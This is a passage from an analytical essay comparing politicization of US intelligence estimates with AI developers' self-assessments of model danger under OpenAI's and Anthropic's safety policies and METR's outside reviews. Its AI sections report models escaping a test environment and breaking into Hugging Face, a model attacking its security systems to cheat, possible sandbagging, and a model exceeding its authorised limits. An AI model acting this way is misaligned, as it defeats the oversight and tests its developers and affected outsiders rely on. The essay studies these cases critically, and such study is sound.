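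George W. Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, later said that he could not rewrite the text for the public because Congress would compare the two versions and accuse the administration of manipulation. Five years earlier, the CIA's public paper on Iraq had been less cautious than the classified estimate. The prospect of a similar comparison prevented substantial rewriting, even where a clearer explanation would have helped.

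### How thin the testing is

A single success cannot show whether the methods usually improve judgements. Agencies rely heavily on structured analytic techniques for alternative analysis, which are set procedures such as listing several hypotheses and comparing the evidence with each. The RAND report *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) found that agencies were using the techniques more but were not systematically evaluating whether they worked. It recommended reviewing groups of papers and interviewing the analysts, managers and readers involved. It also suggested controlled experiments under conditions like those in the agencies.

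The standards rest on beliefs that need testing. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, an academic paper, identifies three: that reviewers can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The third matters most to a policymaker and is the hardest to check by reading analysts' reports. A reviewer can see that an analyst stated assumptions and weighed alternatives, but cannot tell from this whether the conclusion is true.

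Forecasts offer a more direct test. Because Directive 203 attaches percentages to words, a reviewer could count how often the things analysts called "likely" happened. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), another RAND paper, argues that combining forecasting methods with structured techniques would improve analysts' judgements about the future. RAND was still making this case more than twenty years after the Act, which suggests that the agencies have been slow to move from checking how analysts argue to checking whether their judgements prove correct.

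Fingar believes the reforms improved analysis and says Bush told him he had regained confidence in it. Fingar is judging his own work, and he concedes that most of the required standards repackaged what good analysts already did. He also recalls that one of the largest agencies put up almost insurmountable resistance to joint training for new analysts.

Surveys of staff are less reassuring. In 2015 more than 65 per cent of respondents at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted, according to a study quoted by The Intercept (2024). The figure covers editorial disagreements and clashes with established views as well as politicization, so it doesn't measure how much of the distortion was political. But after eight years of written standards, most respondents still did not believe their work reached readers intact.

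In the same study, John Gentry, a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, describes "politicization by omission" during the Obama administration, when some issues disappeared from regular reports because the results might displease superiors. Reviews under section 1019 are poorly suited to finding such omissions because they examine finished papers, and an analyst who expects trouble may never start one.

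### An ombudsman confronts the Director

The ombudsman's office faced a severe test in 2020, when Barry Zulauf, who held the post from 2018 to 2021, received complaints about the handling of intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in American elections. Zulauf (2021) recounts in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the analysts had first asked their own managers for help, almost all without success. They then went to their agencies' ombudsmen, and the ombudsmen of three agencies brought the matter to him. He compared the written analysis with officials' public statements and interviewed both analysts and leaders.

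Zulauf concluded that officials in the Director's office had misrepresented the agencies' assessments. He also found real attempts at politicization and a widespread perception of it. He and his deputy then told the Director, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law and the directives. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket in case Ratcliffe tried to dismiss him. Ratcliffe instead let the report go to the Senate Intelligence Committee unchanged, although he expected criticism from Congress. His successor, Avril Haines, accepted the findings.

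The procedure worked in that a complaint against the most senior intelligence official reached legislators, but it was slow and depended on luck. Zulauf's memorandum to the Senate is dated 6 January 2021, two months after the presidential election. He worked for the officials he was investigating, and the account of Ratcliffe's restraint suggests the case might have ended differently under another Director. Zulauf writes that surveys and evaluations show politicization to be rare, but he lists ways an agency can punish an analyst short of dismissal, such as poor assignments, fewer chances to travel and bad performance reviews.

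### The removals of 2025

None of the Act's three sections on analysis protects the job of an official who approves an unwelcome assessment. In 2025 the National Intelligence Council found that the Venezuelan government did not direct Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. The second Trump administration wanted to show that it did, to justify deporting Venezuelan migrants. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair and another senior official. They had refused to change the assessment, according to Al Jazeera's *Concern Inside the CIA*, an Arabic summary of an Atlantic article.

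Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA to her own headquarters. Her spokesperson said this was "to end the weaponization and politicization of the intelligence community". Betts reports in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that critics saw the moves as a sign that she wanted to make analysts follow the administration's policy.

The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, General Jeffrey Kruse, lost his post the same year. His agency had concluded in a preliminary report that American air strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while President Trump had declared the sites completely destroyed. The order of events does not prove that Kruse was removed because of the report, since there may have been other reasons. The Venezuelan case is stronger evidence of politicization if, as Al Jazeera reports, the officials had first refused to change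 the text.

Fingar chaired the same council in 2007, and supporters of the Bush administration attacked him by name over the Iran estimate. Hayden defended him, and he stayed until the end of 2008. In 2025 the standards were broadly similar and the Venezuelan assessment also stood, but the official in charge of the council was dismissed. A dismissal like this cannot change a paper that the agencies have already approved, but it can make analysts more cautious when they write the next one.

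The administration argues that it is correcting bias left by its predecessors. In July 2025 Ratcliffe, now director of the CIA, released a review of the agencies' 2016 assessment that Russia had interfered in that year's presidential election. He said that agency heads had created "a politically charged environment" that led to an unusual analytic process (Wiggins, 2025). The assessment's principal author, now retired, denied any interference from above on the Russia findings and called the release "100 percent a political move".

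Ratcliffe went further in February 2026, when he ordered the CIA to retract or revise 19 reports. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, successor to the board that had asked for Team B, had identified them in a review of hundreds of the agency's products. The CIA published three of them in redacted form. They dealt with women in white extremist movements, gay and transgender activists in the Middle East, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. Ratcliffe said they fell short of the agency's "high standards of impartiality".

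A former senior intelligence officer who read the three reports disagreed in The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. He found clear judgements, proper sourcing and no advice on policy, and argued that a sensitive topic is not evidence of bias. He noted that the 2025 review of the Russia assessment criticised the hurried process but did not reject the main finding. Outsiders cannot assess the 16 reports that remain secret. A fair test would be whether the board also flagged flawed papers whose conclusions the administration liked.

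The CIA justified the retractions in almost the same words that Directive 203 uses to forbid advocacy. Rules against bias do not settle who should decide whether a paper is biased, and political appointees can use them to remove an unwelcome judgement as well as to protect one.

### Signs of strain in 2026

The CIA's ombudsman surveys analysts every year. The 2026 results are not public, but The Atlantic, as quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*, reported that more employees were worried about political influence on analysis than before Trump's return. Al Jazeera adds that most respondents were satisfied with their immediate managers and thought those managers still tried to protect independent analysis. The CIA replied that it was committed to independent analysis and cited the success of recent operations, which doesn't show whether analysts are free to disagree.

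Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence officers are learning to keep quiet because of dismissals and lost security clearances. She is a former CIA analyst who lost her own White House post in 2025, so she is not a detached observer. In the longer extract published by Homeland Security Newswire under the same title, she also writes that in July 2026 the White House declassified selected raw intelligence to support claims about election interference that the agencies' finished analysis did not support. The safeguards on finished analysis offer little protection if officials can publish raw intelligence instead.

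In March 2026 a member of Congress asked Gabbard whether Iran had posed an imminent threat before the United States attacked it. She replied that deciding what counted as an imminent threat was the president's responsibility, according to The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Stops Judging, It Stops Mattering*. The president decides whether a threat justifies war, but an enemy's abilities, intentions and timing are ordinary subjects for intelligence, and under Directive 203, analysts are not supposed to avoid hard judgements about them.

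Around the time of the November 2026 elections, Reuters reported further damage in an article that The Straits Times ran as *‘Little lily pads’*. Two former officials and one current official said that some analysts were avoiding conclusions at odds with the White House's views. The officials did not say which subjects were involved, and an avoided conclusion leaves no document that would confirm their account.

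### Conditions the safeguards rely on

The safeguards need a legal duty behind them because a Director can rewrite a directive but cannot repeal an Act. Zulauf could accuse his superior of breaking the law, which is stronger than a complaint about poor practice. Congress kept the three sections in force throughout the disputes of 2025. That December it amended a separate requirement for annual training in the standards, according to CounselStack's text of the US Code. The removals took place without any change to the legal duties, which are of limited use if nobody is willing to invoke them.

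Career staff must be able to disagree without losing their careers. The analysts who approached Zulauf took a risk, and he took another by confronting Ratcliffe. An ombudsman can promise confidentiality to someone who complains about a paper, but not to the official who has to sign one. If analysts expect to lose their jobs over an unwelcome finding, it is safer for them to err toward the president's view, whatever the evidence.

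Overseers outside the executive branch also need access to the secret text. In 2007 Congress's access discouraged the White House from rewriting the Iran findings, and in 2021 the Senate committee received a report that embarrassed the Director. But legislators rely on the agencies to send them material. According to Reuters, Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to Congress after the American attack on Iran in June 2025, and again after American forces captured the Venezuelan president in January 2026. Her team accused lawmakers of leaking. The office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025, but Jay Clayton, who became Director in August 2026, has resumed those briefings.

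Finally, more than one agency must see the same evidence and help to write the judgement. The Energy Department could dissent on the Iraqi tubes only because it had its own experts and took part in the joint assessment. In 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the National Intelligence Council, which had relied on the CIA for much of its analysis of Iran and Russia. Five current and former officials told Reuters that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran. The CIA replied that it "participates fully" in the council's work, and the Director's office said that the number of assessments was close to historical levels. Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*, which reproduces another version of the Reuters story, quotes a US intelligence official as saying that the CIA had recently begun to co-author some assessments again. Morgan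 Muir, a former deputy director of national intelligence, warned that without a joint process each official can "pick their own lily pad to listen to". Agencies can still disagree in their own papers, but a president who reads only one agency's work may never learn of the disagreement.

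## 2023 to 2026: AI developers as judges of their own models

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published policies for judging whether their own models are dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its Preparedness Framework that December. Both companies acted voluntarily, but the European Union, California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to have similar policies. Under these policies, the company that earns money from a model also decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold.

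Critics and journalists have described commercial pressure at several stages of that decision. They complain about vague thresholds, hurried tests and rules that the companies later rewrote. None of the reports discussed here describes an executive ordering testers to change a result.

### How OpenAI reaches a finding

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what those safeguards must achieve.

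OpenAI staff run automated tests to judge whether a new model has reached the Critical threshold in hacking. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed it, and they report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model is over or under the threshold, or ask for deeper research, which may involve outside evaluators. It then recommends what to do.

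OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to launch a model. The chief executive also appoints the panel's members and chair, and can decide without the panel. The board can reverse the decision, and one of its committees can review it, but everyone involved before that stage works for the person who makes the decision.

### The wording of the threshold

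Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, or well-defended, systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. The rating therefore depends heavily on how OpenAI interprets words such as "many", "hardened" and "novel".

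In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several specialists who thought the break-in met the Critical standard. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought OpenAI could argue that it did not, because the standard's phrase "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models had used, such as ones that give an attacker control of the core of an operating system.

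OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models had met the threshold, but said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. In September it called a different model the first it had designated Critical, which implies that it had not given the unreleased model that designation.

A similar dispute had arisen in February 2026 over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in hacking ability. Critics said OpenAI had not put in place the required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The policy uses that phrase to describe the risk, but the list of required safeguards beside it contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading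 is possible, since the safeguards are meant to address the risk described, but it also required less of the company. During the Vietnam War, intelligence officers similarly kept their total for enemy troops down by deciding which militias to count.

### Choosing the tests and drawing out the model's abilities

OpenAI does not list its tests or their warning scores in the policy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical online post, points out that readers have to look for the tests in OpenAI's system cards. The policy also allows unequal treatment of welcome and unwelcome results. If the automated scores are low, the panel may conclude that the model is under the threshold and recommend nothing further, but if they are high, it may ask for deeper research before deciding. Starting with automated tests and leaving deeper research for later is reasonable, but a developer that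 investigates only high scores will not find the low scores that are wrong.

Developers choose tests freely when they advertise their models. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) covers the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in announcements of 139 models during 2025. Of 231 benchmarks, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements. The researchers conclude that developers use benchmarks as "flexible narrative devices" that put market positioning ahead of scientific comparison. The study excluded model cards, where developers report much of their safety testing, so it does not show that they choose safety tests in the same way.

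Testers also need to draw out what a model can do, a process called elicitation. They may give it better instructions, software tools, several attempts or extra training. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI promises to test with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It also says it treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

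Anthropic has admitted to weak elicitation. Its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) reproduces an October 2024 review, which found that some tests had not let the model reason step by step or taken the best of several answers. The company judged the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities to be low and began tracking such gaps. It had also finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said the delay had allowed better elicitation, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This explanation is plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the missed deadline itself, but it did loosen the requirement after failing to meet it.

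### Time before launch

In July 2024 the Washington Post, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

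OpenAI denied cutting corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to finish the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had resolved not to work that way again. He also said that OpenAI had planned to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. If so, OpenAI could still have changed which model it launched on the fixed date, which counts against the idea that the outcome was settled in advance.

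The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given safety testers six months for GPT-4 but only days for some newer models. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a news agency summary. One current tester called the shorter testing time "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

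The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives further details from the same report. OpenAI had tested the effect of extra training on misuse only with older, less capable models, and had also run tests on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. OpenAI responded that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that automation had made testing faster, and that it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

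Automation justifies some of the reduction. But rushed capability tests tend to underestimate a model, because testers can't distinguish an ability they had no time to draw out from one the model lacks. More time can therefore change a finding about an AI model, though it probably would not have changed the conclusions of the Iraq estimate.

### Interpreting and publishing the results

OpenAI's panel treats the scores as one part of what the policy calls a "holistic judgment". Anthropic (2026) described how uncertain such judgements can be when it announced version 3.0 of its own policy, writing that fixed capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long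 laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Its evidence included a survey of 16 of its staff. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Because of these doubts, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Pillar's image of a sliding lever fits this situation, because a slight preference for one answer could decide the matter.

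The developer then chooses what outsiders can read. OpenAI may shorten or redact its published results for safety or to protect intellectual property, among other reasons. Anthropic says it will keep redactions to a minimum, but allows them for similar reasons and for privacy and legal compliance. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon. But readers cannot tell whether a missing passage would have been dangerous to publish or embarrassing to the company.

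### Rewriting the policy

A developer can also change its rules before the next finding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy was to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer, which reprinted the remark, also quotes the company's argument that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

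In place of the pledge, Anthropic now separates what it will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which is weaker than a promise to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has largely given up hard commitments, but thinks withdrawing them openly is more honest than quietly breaking them later.

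This is the best-documented effect of competition on a developer's safety rules, because the company gave competition as a reason. It changed the consequences of a finding rather than the finding itself. It may even make it easier for testers to reach honest findings, since they have less reason to avoid a high result if they no longer expect it to stop the company's work.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its own policy partly dependent on its rivals. The policy allows OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met. Fortune (2025) described a broader exception, reporting that OpenAI could release a "critical risk"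 model if a competitor had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Smaller revisions can matter too. In May 2025, the same month Anthropic first activated the stricter set of safeguards it calls ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. Anthropic called the change minor, but the timing leaves open whether it could have met the standard without the change. A year later it revised its threshold for models that could help make novel chemical or biological weapons, to match more closely the danger it was concerned about. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons of most new versions of its policy with the old ones, so outsiders can at least see what it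 has changed.

### Reasons to exaggerate

A finding of danger can also help a developer. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening test results attract attention and advertise a model's power. When a developer warns that its model could help hackers, it also shows investors and customers that the model is good at programming. Developers can promote such results by deciding which evaluators get access and what to feature in a system card. Leicht fears that the public will get used to alarming results that never delay a release, and will then ignore a serious warning.

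Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, describes incentives for AI companies both to downplay and to emphasize AI's risks. She compares them with tobacco companies, which paid for research that cast doubt on the harm from smoking. She also suggests, in what she calls a cynical interpretation, that AI leaders who emphasize or overstate the risks may be presenting themselves as the only people able to manage them. Regulators might then rely on the companies for guidance and give them more control over their own oversight.

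These are arguments about motive, and neither author shows that a developer exaggerated a finding of danger. They do help to show that a developer benefits most from a model that impresses customers and is still safe enough to release on time. A biased developer could therefore exaggerate the model's usefulness and minimise its dangers in the same announcement, calling it a great advance in one part and unproven in the other. Comparing the two parts could expose this bias.

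### Findings against interest

Developers have sometimes reached findings that went against their own interests. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High capability in hacking. In June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards while its models were still approaching the High threshold in biology.

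On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, which was still unfinished. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI had good reason to question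 the first score and accepted the result when a better test confirmed it, which was more even-handed than the CIA's treatment of the spin tests of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

The designation led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and the company warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It had also stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

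But in the same September announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) records. The finding that Astra was dangerous went at least partly against the company's interest, though it also showed off what the model could do. The finding that the safeguards were sufficient served that interest, so it needs more outside scrutiny. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised or manipulative requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one such request in twelve still got past this layer of protection, though OpenAI has others behind it.

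In late September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Shelving a model loses a developer more money than releasing it with a warning, so it is stronger evidence of sincerity. But another incident like the one at Hugging Face would also have been expensive for OpenAI, so caution may have been in its commercial interest by then.

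### How much weight to give a finding

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a tester's interest in the result affects the value of its finding as evidence. Suppose two testers each assess 1,000 new models, of which 200 are over a danger threshold. The neutral tester reports "below" for 30 per cent of the dangerous models and 95 per cent of the safe ones. The tester under commercial pressure reports "below" for 70 per cent of the dangerous models and 99 per cent of the safe ones. The results are as follows.

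| Tester | Report | Dangerous models | Safe models | Chance that a model with this report is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Below" | 60 | 760 | about 7% |
| Pressured | "Below" | 140 | 792 | about 15% |
| Neutral | "Over" | 140 | 40 | about 78% |
| Pressured | "Over" | 60 | 8 | about 88% |

A "below" from the pressured tester is mildly reassuring, since it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 to 15 per cent, but that is twice the chance after a "below" from the neutral tester. An "over" from the pressured tester is more convincing than one from the neutral tester, because the pressured tester hardly ever says it about a safe model. But the pressured tester misses far more of the dangerous models, 140 of the 200 compared with the neutral tester's 60.

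How much extra weight an "over" deserves depends on which results the pressure removes. In this example it removes four-fifths of the false alarms but only a little over half of the correct warnings. If it removed the same share of both, an "over" would be equally reliable from either tester. If the developer stood to gain from its model seeming dangerous, false alarms might return. With 60 correct warnings and 40 false ones, an "over" would mean only a 60 per cent chance of danger. A finding deserves extra weight only if it was against the developer's interest, so it matters that Astra's designation also advertised the model.

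Precautionary designations need a similar adjustment. A developer that applies stronger safeguards whenever it cannot rule out danger will also apply them to some safe models. This may be the right policy, but it makes the designation weaker evidence of what the model can do.

People who judge against their own interest can still be wrong if they lack information. In 1957, the US Army and Navy went against their own interests by accepting a forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, and the forecast was badly wrong.

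### How the comparison with weapons intelligence holds up

*Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy*, an online essay whose author disclaims expertise, deals mainly with how governments react to a shock. The attacks of 11 September 2001 strengthened a faction that already wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, although he was not behind them. The essay suggests that an AI disaster could similarly empower a group with drastic plans that it might carry out badly.

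The author thinks people outside the Bush administration deferred to it too readily on Iraq's weapons, partly because much of the evidence was secret. The essay is not about testing AI models, but customers and governments are in a similar position when a developer reports on an unreleased model.

An intelligence agency writes for a government that it does not control, but at OpenAI the same executive appoints the advisers, receives their recommendation and decides whether to release the model. The testers would know which answer was convenient even without repeated visits like those Vice President Cheney made to the CIA. The closest parallel is the Air Force during the missile gap, which judged a threat while seeking money to meet it and kept some evidence from the other agencies. Those agencies could still print a competing figure in the estimate, whereas an AI developer has no equal partner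 with that right.

AI developers usually have the opposite incentive from the Air Force, Team B and the Bush administration, which were accused of exaggerating threats. A developer can release its model sooner by understating one. Intelligence officials also had reason to fear missing a real danger, since they would share the blame for a surprise attack. If a developer wrongly clears a model, much of the harm may fall on other people, as it did on Hugging Face, whereas the developer bears most of the loss from wrongly holding back a safe model. Lawsuits, regulation and public anger could make the company bear some of the harm from a wrongly cleared model, but they come after the release.

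A finding about an AI model is easier to check than claims about Soviet missiles or Iraqi laboratories were. A developer can repeat a test with more time or better tools, and a second team can try to reproduce the result within weeks. Analysts waited years for satellites to show how few missiles the Soviets had, and decades for records that showed what Team B had got wrong.

But a developer that wants to clear a model has to show that an ability is absent. Each untried prompt or tool might draw out an ability that earlier tests missed, much as each unphotographed area of the Soviet Union might have hidden a launch site. The Air Force used the gaps in coverage to argue that the threat was larger, whereas a developer is tempted to stop testing while the results are still convenient.

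A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging when it makes a safety test misleading, and says it will either overcome the problem or assume that the model is more capable than its score suggests. The problem affects tests of behaviour as well as ability. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of one set of tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, or it may have recognised the trap. If it recognised the trap, Jervis's game between hiders and finders could resume between a developer and its own model.

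Outsiders can help with these problems only if they can examine the model and the reasoning before release. OpenAI promises to work with independent testers when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and when independent testing is "available and feasible". OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee.

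## February to November 2026: outside reviews of one developer's risk findings

During 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, reviewed Anthropic's findings about whether AI was automating AI research. Anthropic gave METR internal evidence that other outsiders could not see. In May METR concluded that the company's main evidence, a survey of 16 employees, did not support its finding of very low risk, but METR accepted the finding for other reasons. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and wrote that the company had understated the acceleration in public. Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in question.

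These reviews are the closest AI counterpart to a contested intelligence estimate, because two organisations separately judged much of the same evidence and published their disagreement. They cover automated research because an AI that speeds up development of its successors leaves people less time to prepare for each new danger.

### The survey behind the February finding

Anthropic's February finding on Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the survey, because the model scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of independent work. Anthropic had not published the survey questions but shared them with METR, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes them.

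The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not do this job could not fully automate AI research. It also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, since it understood AI research best. Anthropic therefore concluded that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

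Eleven of the 16 employees chose the lowest answer, "unlikely". Anthropic sent direct messages to the other five and reported afterwards that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in its risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

### METR's criticisms

METR's first objection was that the lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 per cent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1 per cent would have given the same answer as sixteen who each put it at 45 per cent, though only the first group's views would have supported a finding of very low risk. METR suggested adding an answer for chances below 1 per cent, or letting people write in any percentage.

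The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title included "ASL-4", the level of safeguards above the one Anthropic had activated in 2025, and employees read in the opening line that the survey was a main input to "ruling out or in" that level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not think it improper to state the survey's purpose, but it thought employees might lean toward the answer the company seemed to expect.

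The follow-up messages raised a similar concern. Anthropic sent them only to the people whose answers implied a higher risk, and METR thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than when filling in a form. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges. A company has good reason to check a surprising answer with serious consequences. But if some of the five had misread the question, some of the other eleven might have too, and no one would have noticed.

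Anthropic reported the same answer for everyone, but one of the five never gave it directly. The company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but a missing answer should not be counted as a "no". METR wrote that an accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers of less than 50 per cent, some given after follow-up, and one person who did not answer directly.

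METR also doubted that employees could judge such questions well, partly because of a trial it ran in 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes how METR recruited 16 experienced software developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers thought the tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer with them. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but people can still misjudge the help they get. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents reported a median threefold increase in their speed but only a 1.4- to twofold increase in the value of their work, so the answer depends a good deal on which of these a survey asks about.

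*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes a similar complaint about a later Anthropic staff survey. Redwood asked what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it, and suggested that Anthropic say so if it did not consider the survey very meaningful.

The objection most relevant to later events was to the argument, not the survey. METR pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for example by doing the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while people still chose the direction. Showing that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher therefore did not show that the danger was low. METR also thought Anthropic was probably right to treat AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology, but wanted it to argue for this explicitly,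 which it had not done.

### Agreement on other evidence

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately supplied other information, including examples of the model's mistakes, that METR thought pointed toward lower risk, but METR still needed the outside evidence to reach its conclusion.

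Much of that evidence did not exist in February, so METR confirmed that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but not that the company had good enough grounds for it at the time. METR wrote in its summary that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original report.

The nondisclosure agreement between METR and Anthropic allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review, but it did not do so and removed nothing from the text. METR called the arrangement a pilot and said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. METR had sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April, so Anthropic knew what the review said when it allowed publication.

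METR published two versions of its review. One assessed the risk report as it then stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would make two promised corrections. The company was to disclose the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, because omitting it had slightly overstated the result. METR recommended the original version to readers. By comparing the two, readers can see both the errors and the corrections, which they could not do if METR had settled the matter privately and published only the final text.

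### Whether the July models crossed the line

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. It listed a revised threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic now meets the threshold if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI helps double the earlier pace of progress.

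To judge whether the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic compares it both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. For the doubling to count, automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, because a company can write twice as much code without its models improving twice as fast.

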